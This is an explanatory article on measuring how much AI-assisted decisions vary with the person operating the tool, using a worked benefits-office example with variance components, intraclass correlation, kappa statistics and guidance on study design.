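# Measuring how much an AI-assisted decision depends on who operates the AI

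## What it means for a result to depend on the operator

Two people can give the same case to the same AI tool and get different results because they set the tool up differently, worded the request differently, or one trusted an answer that the other rejected. Operator variance is the part of the variation in outcomes that comes from who operated the tool, with the case and the tool held fixed. An operator here is anyone who configures an AI tool, prompts it (types the request it responds to) or decides what to do with its output. AI companies often use the word more narrowly, for a business that deploys a model. A case is one item that needs a decision, such as a patient, a scan, a claim or a text.

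The methods for measuring this kind of dependence are older than AI. Engineers developed them for factory gauges, and psychologists later ran similar experiments on professional judgment, where no instrument was involved.

### A claim in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has six caseworkers: Ames, Brandt, Castillo, Dube, Eklund and Farah. They all use the same AI chatbot, which reads a claim for a hardship payment and returns a score from 0 to 100 for how well the evidence supports it. The office pays claims that score above 50. Normally a claim goes to whichever caseworker is free, but this time the manager gives the same claim to all six separately. The claimant is a cleaner whose shifts change from week to week. Her hours fell in the spring, and one of her payslips is missing.

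A person can affect the result at three points. The first is when somebody configures the tool, before the claim arrives. The configuration includes the model version, the system prompt (instructions the model receives before every request), the temperature (a number that controls how random the output is), any tools such as document search, the output format and the decision threshold. This office has fixed the threshold at 50 but lets caseworkers write their own system prompts. Ames has used hers to tell the assistant to mark claims down for every missing document, while Brandt has never opened the settings.

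The operators then prompt the assistant in different ways. Brandt uploads the whole file and asks for a score. Farah types a four-line summary from memory. Eklund uploads the file too, but adds that this employer is always late with payslips. The assistant has different material each time, and the scores differ.

Finally, the caseworker accepts, edits or overrides the number. An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Castillo and Dube both get a 47, which means a refusal. Dube finds that slightly harsh and enters 49, but the cleaner still gets nothing. Castillo, who has handled dozens of claims from the same employer, enters 55 and pays the cleaner.

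| Caseworker | Assistant's score | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 44 | 44 | Refused |
| Brandt | 58 | 58 | Paid |
| Castillo | 47 | 55 | Paid (override) |
| Dube | 47 | 49 | Refused (edit) |
| Eklund | 61 | 61 | Paid |
| Farah | 53 | 46 | Refused (override) |

Three of the six caseworkers pay the claim. Normally nobody would notice the disagreement, because only one caseworker would have seen the claim, and each of these scores looks reasonable on its own. Kahneman likewise told The Conversation that this kind of variation in human judgment shows up only across a set of judgments.

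### Names for the differences

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator handles the same case again with the same tool. Brandt scored the cleaner's claim at 58. If she scores it again next month, having forgotten it, and gets 57, her repeatability on that claim is good. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different operators handle the same case with the same tool. It is poor on this claim, because Ames's and Eklund's scores are 17 points apart.

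Both usages follow ASTM's *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2017), a standards body's guide to measuring manufactured objects. Reproducibility has wider meanings elsewhere. In JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, the location and the measuring system can change along with the operator. Scientists usually use the word even more broadly, to mean that another team can repeat a published experiment and get the same results.

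A reproducibility figure doesn't show how the operators differ. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) distinguishes the ways radiation oncologists can differ when they outline tumours to plan treatment. An oncologist who consistently draws larger outlines than colleagues shows a level difference, meaning that one operator's results are higher or lower than another's across all cases. Ames's scores also show a level difference, at about eight points below the office average on every type of claim.

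A pattern difference is a disagreement about particular cases that the operators' average levels do not explain. Farah's average matches the office's almost exactly, but he distrusts irregular income. He gives the cleaner 46, and he gives a salaried clerk with a similar shortfall a higher score than anyone else does. The manager could correct for Ames by adding eight points to every score Ames submits, but Farah's scores would need different corrections for different cases.

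Occasion variation is the same operator acting differently on the same case at different times. Dube reached his 49 on a Monday morning. Late on a Friday, in a hurry and not recognising the claim, he types a shorter prompt, gets a more favourable answer and finishes at 56. Wahid and colleagues list fatigue and time pressure as typical causes. They count occasion variation as a subset of pattern differences, because the two can't be separated in a study where everyone sees each case once. Occasion variation can be large even without a chatbot. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, cites software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

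### Variance and bias

All of these terms describe how far results lie from one another, not how far they lie from the right answer. ASTM defines bias as the difference between an accepted reference value for an object and the average of the measurements people make of it. Suppose a tribunal later finds that the cleaner's claim deserved a 70. The six final scores average about 52, so the office has a bias of roughly 18 points downwards on this claim, in addition to the scatter from 44 to 61.

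Suppose the manager then locks the settings, supplies one compulsory prompt and forbids overrides, and all six caseworkers get 45. Operator variance on the claim falls to zero, but every caseworker is now 25 points off, which is worse than the average error before. The cleaner's chance of payment drops from 50% to zero.

Scatter can be measured without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a shooting range. Someone looking at the back of a target can see whose shots are scattered, but not whose are accurate, because the bull's-eye isn't visible. A benefits office is usually in that position, because few claims reach a tribunal. It can measure operator variance with the files it already has, but a low figure would not be evidence that its decisions are right.

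Bias and variance can also be hard to tell apart, because the same difference between operators can count as either. The engineering handbook from NIST, the US measurement institute, lists differences among operators as a source of bias. For a claimant who is always assigned to Ames, the missing eight points are a bias, but for the office they are one contribution to the spread among six people.

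Kahneman and his co-authors call such spread "noise" and reserve the word for unwanted variability. "Operator variance" is more neutral and includes differences that may be worth having, such as Castillo's knowledge of the cleaner's employer.

### Gauge studies and noise audits

The question comes from manufacturing. Two workers can measure the same gasket with the same gauge and record different thicknesses. Before adjusting the machine that makes the gaskets, engineers need to know how much of the variation in their records comes from the measuring. According to *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021), General Motors developed a procedure for this in the 1960s and handed it to the Automotive Industry Action Group in 1989. "R&R" stands for repeatability and reproducibility.

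In such a study, two or more operators each measure the same three to ten parts, two or three times apiece. Wheeler's example has three operators, five parts and two rounds, for a total of 30 readings. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every operator measures every part. The repeat rounds show how much one operator's readings of the same part vary, and engineers can compare that variation with the differences between operators. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a manual for statistical software, tells users to pick the operators at random and to choose parts from the whole range of sizes the process produces. Wheeler considers this way of collecting data sound, but he thinks the procedure as a whole has had fundamental problems from the start.

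In its standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, ISO (1994) lists the operator first among the factors that make results vary. It expects results from different operators or different equipment to differ more than results from one operator who repeats a measurement after a short interval.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman applied the idea to work in which a person's judgment is the only instrument. His best-known experiment took place at a large insurance company and involved no AI. The company treated its underwriters, the staff who set the price of a policy, as interchangeable, and assigned cases to them more or less at random. For the experiment, company staff wrote a set of cases, and about 50 underwriters each set a dollar premium for the same cases, as Kahneman describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman*. He calls this design a noise audit.

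Kahneman also asked the company's executives to predict how much the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, as a percentage of the pair's average. He told Freakonomics that nearly everyone thinks of a number around 10%. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), strategy+business' review of *Noise*, compares the results with a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, whose median answer was the same. The actual median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among the company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. (In talks Kahneman tends to round both to 50%.) Insurance Thought Leadership offers premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 as an example of an extreme disagreement, but the gap of $7,200 is 55% of the pair's average of $13,100, so the example is typical.

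Experience did not reduce the differences, and the company did not know they existed. In a 2022 interview with *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kahneman attributed this to underwriters never learning whether a premium was right and growing confident once they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions. In the terms of gauge studies, they mistake good repeatability for accuracy. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*, reports similar differences at an investment firm in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Analysts there valued one company from the same accounts, supposedly with the same methods, and differed by 44% on average.

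These striking numbers come from a few firms, through the people who ran or promoted the audits. The gap between two underwriters on one case also combines their level difference, their pattern difference and day-to-day variation in each one's judgment. And a percentage gap is a poor guide to consequences. By the insurer's measure, the six caseworkers agree fairly well, with a median difference of about 17% between two of them on the cleaner's claim. They still split three to three on whether to pay her, because the threshold runs through the middle of their scores.

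### What generative AI changes

A gauge has few settings, so engineers can list the ones that matter and test them. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* lists operators separately from gauges and their configurations as things for the planner to consider. SAS, a statistical software company, lets "operator" stand for a set-up procedure when the process is automatic. Human operators are disappearing from many factories. *Measurement Errors* (2024), an essay on industrial practice, compares the nurse who once pumped up a blood-pressure cuff and read a dial with the patient who now presses a button, and raises the possibility that reproducibility between people is a concern left over from manual measurement.

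Writers on noise hoped for something similar from algorithms. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology that an algorithm given the same problem twice will return the same answer. That is true of a fixed scoring formula but not of the assistant in the benefits office, for two reasons.

One reason is that caseworkers type free text, so nobody can list all the tool's possible settings, and each caseworker in effect rebuilds part of the instrument for every claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that changing a prompt's format can change a model's responses even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance. The other reason is sampling variation, the differences between outputs when the same model is given an identical prompt again. Dube could paste in the same words twice and get 47, then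 52. According to the chapter, this matters little for questions with two possible answers, which most models answer consistently, and more for open-ended writing. Repeatability in a gauge study mostly reflects the equipment, but with a chatbot it reflects both the model's sampling and the operator's own inconsistency, and separating the two takes extra runs.

Users may not know any of this. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot. They had picked up their prompting habits haphazardly, some from social media, and the habits conflicted. One strategy was to be as descriptive as possible, and another was to split the task into several short prompts because long ones lose details. Participants commonly believed that asking the same question later would get the same answer as long as Copilot's sources had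 not changed. Caseworkers with these habits would produce different scores even if they agreed completely on the benefit rules, and one who got a 47 by chance would see no reason to ask again.

AI evaluation does not yet appear to have a settled name for operator variance, or a standard for measuring it. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter attributes most of the variability in AI evaluation to four mechanisms, none of which is the operator: prompt sensitivity, sampling, disagreement among graders, and the choice of test questions. The chapter's equations do contain a "person" term, but it stands for the AI model under test, a usage that comes from the theory of school exams. Other papers name related quantities. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) measures "inter-prompt reliability", the agreement between differently worded prompts with the same meaning, regardless of who wrote them. *Measuring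 Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) has a "cross-user-LLM variance", in which the users are language models. Verdicts agreed 79.1% of the time when the same simulated user repeated a conversation and about 73% of the time between different simulated users, so most of the disagreement was present even when the user stayed the same.

The closest match in name is the "inter-operator reproducibility" in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell which way the symbols on an eye chart point. Different operators ran the same model in the same mode, with the same prompt and chart. They always got the same direction from Claude's fast mode and from the slower "thinking" modes of GPT and Grok, but agreement was only 60% for Claude's thinking mode and 50% for Grok's fast mode. Because the operators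 could not change the wording, much or perhaps all of that disagreement could be sampling variation, which would also appear if one person ran the test twice. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of prompts. When researchers do not measure sampling variation separately, it ends up in their estimates of the factors they did measure.

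## Splitting the variance into its sources

To separate sampling variation from the caseworkers' share of the variance, the manager of the benefits office has to measure both. The cleaner's claim is not enough, because each caseworker scored it only once. So the manager has all six caseworkers score the same 20 old claims with the assistant. They score them again a month later, when they have forgotten the details, which brings the total to 240 scores.

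Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in points, but variances have the advantage that they add up when the causes are independent. If one cause has a standard deviation of 3 points and another has 4, their combined standard deviation is 5 points rather than 7, because the variances sum to 9 + 16 = 25. The manager can therefore divide the total variance among its sources.

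### A score as a sum of five terms

The standard model for a crossed design writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + case + operator + case-by-operator + remainder

In symbols, yᵢⱼₖ = μ + cᵢ + oⱼ + (co)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ for claim i, caseworker j and round k.

The overall mean in this office is 58. The case term is how far a claim's average score across operators lies above or below 58. The office wants this term to vary a lot, since strong and weak claims ought to get different scores. The operator term is the level difference, which is −8 for Ames.

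The case-by-operator term is the pattern difference. Suppose a fruit picker's claim averages 64. Farah's level matches the office's, so the first three terms predict 64 from him too. But he distrusts irregular income and tends to give this claim about 55, so his case-by-operator term for it is −9. The remainder covers differences between scores that the same caseworker gives the same claim, which come from both occasion variation and sampling variation. If Farah enters 57 in the first round, his remainder is +2, and the sum is 58 + 6 + 0 − 9 + 2 = 57.

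Statisticians call this a random-effects model because it treats the claims and the caseworkers as draws from larger groups, such as all the people the office might hire. Each term averages zero, and the variance it contributes to the total is called its variance component. Not every factor suits this treatment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but AI models as fixed, because researchers pick a model on purpose and seldom want to generalise to all models. By the same reasoning, the office can treat its one chatbot as fixed and its caseworkers as random, since it will have other caseworkers in a few years.

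The model also assumes that the terms are independent and that the remainder has the same variance for everyone. If Dube is more erratic than Brandt, the office still gets a single estimate of that variance, which is too low for Dube and too high for Brandt.

### From mean squares to components

The calculation starts from mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences. For the caseworkers' mean square, the manager averages each person's 40 scores and compares each average with 58.

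| Caseworker | Average of 40 scores | Distance from 58 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 50 | −8 | 64 |
| Brandt | 60.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Castillo | 59.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Dube | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Eklund | 62 | 4 | 16 |
| Farah | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The squares sum to 88.5. Multiplying by the 40 scores behind each average gives 3,540, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of caseworkers, because the six distances must sum to zero) gives a mean square of 708. The same procedure gives 1,268 for the claims. For the remainder, the manager halves the squared difference between the scores in each of the 120 repeat pairs and averages the results to get 20. The claim-by-caseworker mean square, 68, measures how far each caseworker's average on a claim is from the value expected given the claim's average and the caseworker's overall average.

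A mean square is not yet a component. Six caseworkers with identical habits would still have slightly different averages, by luck, so the 708 contains some of the pattern and remainder variance too. Statistical theory gives the expected mixture:

| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1268 | remainder + 2 × pattern + 12 × case | 100 | 62.5% |
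| Caseworkers | 708 | remainder + 2 × pattern + 40 × level | 16 | 10% |
| Claim-by-caseworker | 68 | remainder + 2 × pattern | 24 | 15% |
| Remainder | 20 | remainder | 20 | 12.5% |

Each multiplier is the number of scores behind an average, which is two for one caseworker on one claim, 12 for a claim and 40 for a caseworker. The manager can now solve from the bottom row upwards. The pattern component is (68 − 20) / 2 = 24, the level component is (708 − 68) / 40 = 16, and the case component is (1268 − 68) / 12 = 100. This is the method of moments, which the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes as the crudest of the common estimators and the one needing the least computation. Messing uses a likelihood-based method instead.

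The components sum to 160, of which the two operator terms, level and pattern, make up 40, or 25%. Pattern is the larger of the two, which affects what the manager should do. In Messing's view, a rater whose average is far off should be recalibrated or removed, whereas large disagreements about particular items are a reason to examine those items more closely.

The level component also depends heavily on one caseworker, Ames, who accounts for 64 of the 88.5 in the caseworker table. If Ames leaves and the other components stay the same, the level component drops from 16 to about 1 for the remaining five caseworkers.

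### Separating the caseworker from the chatbot

The remainder of 20 still combines occasion variation with sampling variation. To separate them, the office can save everything the assistant received for each score, including the settings and uploaded files, and rerun it unchanged on the same model version. No caseworker is involved in the rerun, so any difference between the two outputs is sampling variation. If the squared difference averages 16, the sampling component is 8, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. That leaves 12 for occasion variation.

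This subtraction is correct only if a change in the assistant's score changes the caseworker's final score by the same amount. Castillo, for example, might have entered 55 for the cleaner whether the assistant returned 47 or 52. If caseworkers often override the assistant, its outputs vary more than their decisions do, and the 8 is too high.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how much rewording a question changes AI models' answers, splits variance into item, prompt and run components. It doesn't rerun the prompts and assumes that the run component is negligible, so its prompt component is an upper bound on the variance caused by rewording.

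Without a second round, the manager would lose still more information, because each cell would have only one score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that the interaction and the error then merge into a single noise term. In the office, that term would be a variance component of 44.

Wahid and colleagues use a formula from Kahneman's book in which the squared noise of a group of judges is the sum of squared level noise and squared pattern noise, with occasion noise included in the pattern part. For the six caseworkers, that is 16 + (24 + 12) = 52. The chatbot's sampling adds 8, a term that a formula for unaided human judges doesn't need. The total is 60, or a standard deviation of about 7.7 points.

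### How often two caseworkers disagree about payment

A claimant is either paid or not, and her chances depend on how close her claim is to the threshold of 50, so a variance component alone doesn't determine them.

For any one claim the case term is fixed, so scores from randomly chosen caseworkers vary around the claim's average with a variance of 60. If they follow a bell curve, a claim that averages 55 scores above 50 about 74% of the time. Two random caseworkers disagree when one pays and the other refuses, which happens with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38%. The same calculation for other claims gives:

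| Claim's average score | Chance that two caseworkers disagree |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 55 | 38% |
| 60 | 18% |
| 65 | 5% |
| 70 | 1% |

The same spread in points rarely changes the decision on a strong claim but makes the decision on a borderline one nearly random. An office with mostly clear-cut claims could therefore tolerate more operator variance than one with mostly marginal claims.

The table can also be used to compare remedies. On the claim averaging 55, removing all sampling variation would lower the disagreement rate only from 38% to 37%, while giving all caseworkers the same level would lower it to 35%. Removing both level and pattern differences between caseworkers would lower it to 23%, with the remaining disagreements due to caseworkers and the model varying from one occasion to the next. Level and pattern differences make up a quarter of the total variance, but removing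 them would prevent about two-fifths of the disagreements on this claim. None of these percentages can be read directly from the variance components.

### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often summarise such a study with the intraclass correlation, which is the expected correlation between the scores that two randomly chosen caseworkers give the same claim. The two scores share only the case term, so their covariance is 100. Each score has a total variance of 160, so the correlation is 100/160 = 0.625.

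A study without repeats can estimate the same number from three mean squares. With k raters and n cases, Liljequist and colleagues derive

ICC = (MS cases − MS error) / (MS cases + (k − 1) × MS error + (k/n) × (MS raters − MS error))

The expected values from one round in the benefits office are 644 for claims, 364 for caseworkers and 44 for the merged noise. The formula then gives 600/960, which is again 0.625.

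This is the version for absolute agreement, which counts Ames's harshness as a fault. The consistency version leaves the level component out of the denominator and gives 100/144, or 0.69. It suits an office that only ranks claims, for example to decide which to process first, because a caseworker who is equally harsh on everyone doesn't change the order. It is the wrong version for payments above a fixed threshold. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, because a clear gap between them suggests that raters differ in level. They also warn that an older one-way formula, still in common use, is misleading when raters differ in this way.

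Both versions depend on the cases as well as the caseworkers. If the manager had picked only borderline claims, with a case variance of 25 instead of 100, the agreement figure would have fallen to 25/85, or 0.29, even with the same people working in the same way. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports values for single essay ratings between 0.24 and 0.78, depending on the essay topic and on which part of the data the researchers used. A published intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the mix of cases is also known.

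### Averaging several operators

If one caseworker's score is too unreliable, the office could average the scores of several. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, predicts how much that would help. A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study then uses them to predict the reliability of untried designs.

When k different caseworkers each score a claim once, independently, the variance of their average score includes the whole case component but only 1/k of everything else. The average's reliability is 100 / (100 + 60/k), which is 0.77 for two caseworkers, 0.83 for three and 0.87 for four. Adding the second caseworker raises reliability by 0.14, and adding the fourth raises it by less than 0.04.

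How much averaging improves reliability depends on who or what repeats the scoring. If Dube scores the claim k times, averaging reduces the remainder but not the effects of his level and habits, so the reliability is 100 / (140 + 20/k). Rerunning a single saved prompt k times reduces only the sampling component, so the reliability is 100 / (152 + 8/k).

| Scores averaged | Different caseworkers | One caseworker, new prompt each time | One saved prompt, rerun |
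|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

If a caseworker presses "regenerate" 50 times and averages the answers, the result will be very stable but still less reliable than the average of two colleagues' answers. Averaging over more answers or more caseworkers does not remove harshness that all caseworkers share.

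*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) tests this kind of projection on repeated queries that ask AI models to recommend brands. In one data set, variance components from the first 10 rounds predicted the measured reliability of 20-round and 50-round averages with an error of at most 0.038. The test covers reruns, where each round is much like the last. A prediction about extra caseworkers is riskier, because the office has data on only six people and the seventh may be like Ames.

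Averaging also changes how much each component matters. The mean of all 240 scores, which the office might use to forecast its budget, has a variance of 100/20 + 16/6 + 24/120 + 20/240, or about 8. The remainder falls from an eighth of the variance in a single score to 1% of the variance in the mean, while the level component rises from a tenth to a third because it is averaged over only six caseworkers.

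Messing found the same contrast when three AI judges rated the safety of 141 answers from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Rerun noise was large for individual answers but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average, whereas the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with eight reruns of everything, cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. Reruns are therefore poor value for estimating a benchmark average, but they matter more to a claimant whose payment depends on one run.

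### Human and AI essay raters

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this method to an American school exam in Chinese. Thirty university students each wrote two stories from picture prompts and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven AI models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models, all old by now, were ChatGPT-3.5, 4.0, 4o and o1, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave them the official scoring rules and sample answers. The study varied the model instead of the operator, so it measures how scores change when someone switches models.

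For the stories, the components that matter most for comparing the raters were:

| Component | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Rater (level) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Student-by-rater | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Task-by-rater | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 |

The two humans differed more in average strictness than the AI raters did, but they agreed much more on which student had written the better text. All the terms that involve raters, including the remainder, add up to about a third of the total variance for the humans and half for the AI models.

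Song and colleagues project a generalizability coefficient of 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI with two tasks of each type and two raters. This coefficient measures how consistent the rankings are, so it ignores differences in level, on which the humans did worse. For an exam with a pass mark, the humans' advantage would be smaller than it is on this coefficient.

Each rater scored each text only once, so we can't tell whether the AI remainder of 0.311 in the table arises because different models consistently favor different texts or because each model would have given a different score on a second attempt. The human level component is based on the difference between two people.

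One result goes against the simple averaging formula. For the emails, one human plus one AI rater gave more reliable scores than one human plus two AI raters. Adding the second AI rater cut the human's share of the average from a half to a third. The 60/k in the office's formula assumes that all operators are equally good, but adding a worse one can make the average less reliable.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran a larger study with newer models and repeated the scoring, which Song and colleagues had not done. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, with one fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Differences between essays, including their topics, made up about 60% of the variance. Differences in the models' average scores accounted for 16.7%, disagreements between models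 about particular essays for 14.3%, and differences between repeated scorings by the same model for 7.8%. The small remainder came from some models being harsher on certain topics. Most of the disagreement was therefore between models, and rerunning one model would not have revealed it.

The levels ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below them, on a scale of 0 to 1000, but all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change an ordinary correlation, so by that measure Ames would look no worse than anyone else in the benefits office. Trained people can do much better than these models on level. In a set of English essays that Sunkavalli also used, two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the AI judges spanned 15 to 33% of it.

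### Agreement on categories

Many decisions have no score, only a label such as "pay" or "refuse". Raw agreement is the percentage of cases to which two people give the same label. It is easy to understand, but when one label is common it overstates how consistently they judge cases. Two caseworkers who each pay 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, c, given how often each rater uses each label:

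kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

When one outcome is rare, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example without AI in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs for an inherited abnormality and decided whether each was fit for breeding. On the left eyes, they agreed in 53 cases, or 88%. But one answered "yes" 58 times and the other 53 times, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements consisted of 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

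The low value partly reflects real disagreement about which eyes were unfit. The specialists agreed on only one unfit eye, while seven others got a "no" from just one of them. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label, which was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". They also discuss an adjusted kappa, equal to twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.77 for the real dogs. Because it only rescales raw agreement, it can still be high when raters disagree about a rare label, which is the problem kappa was meant to fix. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for a similar reason, since AI judges that check for refusals sometimes answer "no" almost every time.

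The benefits office would have the same problem. Its variance components imply that two randomly chosen caseworkers make different payment decisions on about 23% of all claims, with a kappa of about 0.4. This kappa is well below the intraclass correlation of 0.625 because a label discards how close the scores were. If the office lowered its threshold from 50 to 37, with the same caseworkers and the same scores, it would pay about 95% of claims. The disagreement rate would fall to about 7%, but kappa would also fall, to about 0.3.

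Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more by averaging the agreement over all pairs. The six decisions on the cleaner's claim form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs agree (three pairs among those who paid and three among those who refused), so the observed agreement on that claim is 40%. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists two weaknesses of Fleiss' kappa: it needs the same number of ratings for every case, and it ignores any order among the labels.

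Krippendorff's alpha avoids both. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. With the labels "refuse", "pay in part" and "pay in full", a disagreement between "refuse" and "pay in full" can count more than one between neighbouring labels. Alpha also uses whatever pairs of ratings exist, so it can still be calculated when a caseworker misses some cases. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, consider Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha the most flexible measures for unordered labels. The rare-outcome problem can still affect both measures.

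All of these coefficients reduce disagreement to one figure. To keep the separate sources, researchers can use a logistic version of the variance model. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of payment divided by the chance of refusal:

log-odds of payment = overall level + case + operator + case-by-operator

The sum no longer includes the remainder, because chance now enters through the yes-or-no outcome itself. For a claim with payment probability q, the variance due to chance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. The model also reproduces the threshold effect. A caseworker whose operator term is −1 lowers a 50% chance of payment to 27%, but a 99% chance only to 97%.

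Yes-or-no data contain less information than scores, so they need more repeats. If each caseworker decides each claim only once, an unusual refusal could reflect a firm opinion or bad luck, and according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, no statistic can be used to distinguish the two. The choice of scale can also change the shares. When Messing analysed right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, differences between the questions made up about 72% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 71% on the logistic one, but the share for prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

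### Cut-offs from the factory

Engineers have fixed standards for how much variance may come from repeatability and reproducibility. According to Statistics By Jim's *What is Gage R&R?*, the two together should make up less than 1% of the total variance. Between 1% and 9% is borderline, depending on the application, and anything above 9% is unacceptable. As shares of the total standard deviation, these limits are 10% and 30%. In the site's example, three operators measure the thickness of ten parts three times each. Repeatability accounts for 3.10% of the variance and reproducibility for 7.56%. Together they exceed the 9% limit, so the gauge fails, and improvements should start with the operators.

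The benefits office fails because its total is four times the upper limit. In the scheme that JMP uses, that total is reproducibility (the level component plus the pattern component, 25% of the variance) plus repeatability (the remainder, 12.5%). The trained exam raters in Song and colleagues' study would fail too, because their total is about a third of the variance in their story scores.

These limits come from manufacturing quality control, where parts have a physical size and a better gauge or more training can usually make the operators' measurements agree. They aren't based on the harm that a wrong decision does to a claimant or a patient. Whether operators meet them also depends on the mix of cases, as the intraclass correlation does. If the manager had chosen claims with a standard deviation of 25 points instead of 10, the figure for the same six caseworkers would have been just under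 9%.

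## Designing a study that isolates the operator

The manager's figures came from six caseworkers who each scored 20 old claims twice. To learn about caseworkers in general, the manager needs to include more of them and keep everything except the people constant.

### The protocol

The manager starts by freezing the model version. If the supplier updates the assistant during the study, caseworkers who finish late will have used a different version from those who finished early, and any resulting difference in their decisions will look like operator variance. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, advises testers of US military systems to hold the system fixed during a test and to repeat the test after updates, because even small changes can noticeably affect performance.

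Caseworkers control whatever they normally do. In this office that includes the system prompt, so Ames keeps her instruction about missing documents. If everyone had to use the same system prompt, the study would cover only prompting and judging. But the manager switches off any memory of earlier conversations, because otherwise the answer on a caseworker's tenth claim could depend on the previous nine.

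The caseworkers and the claims should both be drawn at random from the office's own. Volunteers would probably include too many people who like the assistant. O'Brien also suggests recording users' experience, expertise, mental workload and available time. Sometimes a random draw contains too few of the cases that matter most. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance*, tested an AI tool for breast ultrasound and deliberately included extra malignant tumours. Including more of them gives better information about cancers, but the resulting agreement figures don't carry over directly to a normal caseload.

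Every caseworker then handles every claim, alone and in a different random order. Some claims come back a month later with the names and dates changed. Barinov and colleagues repeated 50 of their 500 cases after four weeks, but the three radiologists read those repeats without the AI's output, so the study couldn't show whether the tool changed how consistent each radiologist was. In the benefits office, caseworkers should have the assistant both times.

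The software logs every message, uploaded file, setting and answer, including answers that a caseworker discarded. Without this log, nobody can tell whether two people got different answers because of their wording or by chance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If each message were rerun 20 times and one produced the emergency advice 19 times and the other three times, the wording would be responsible. If both produced it about half the time, the cause would be chance.

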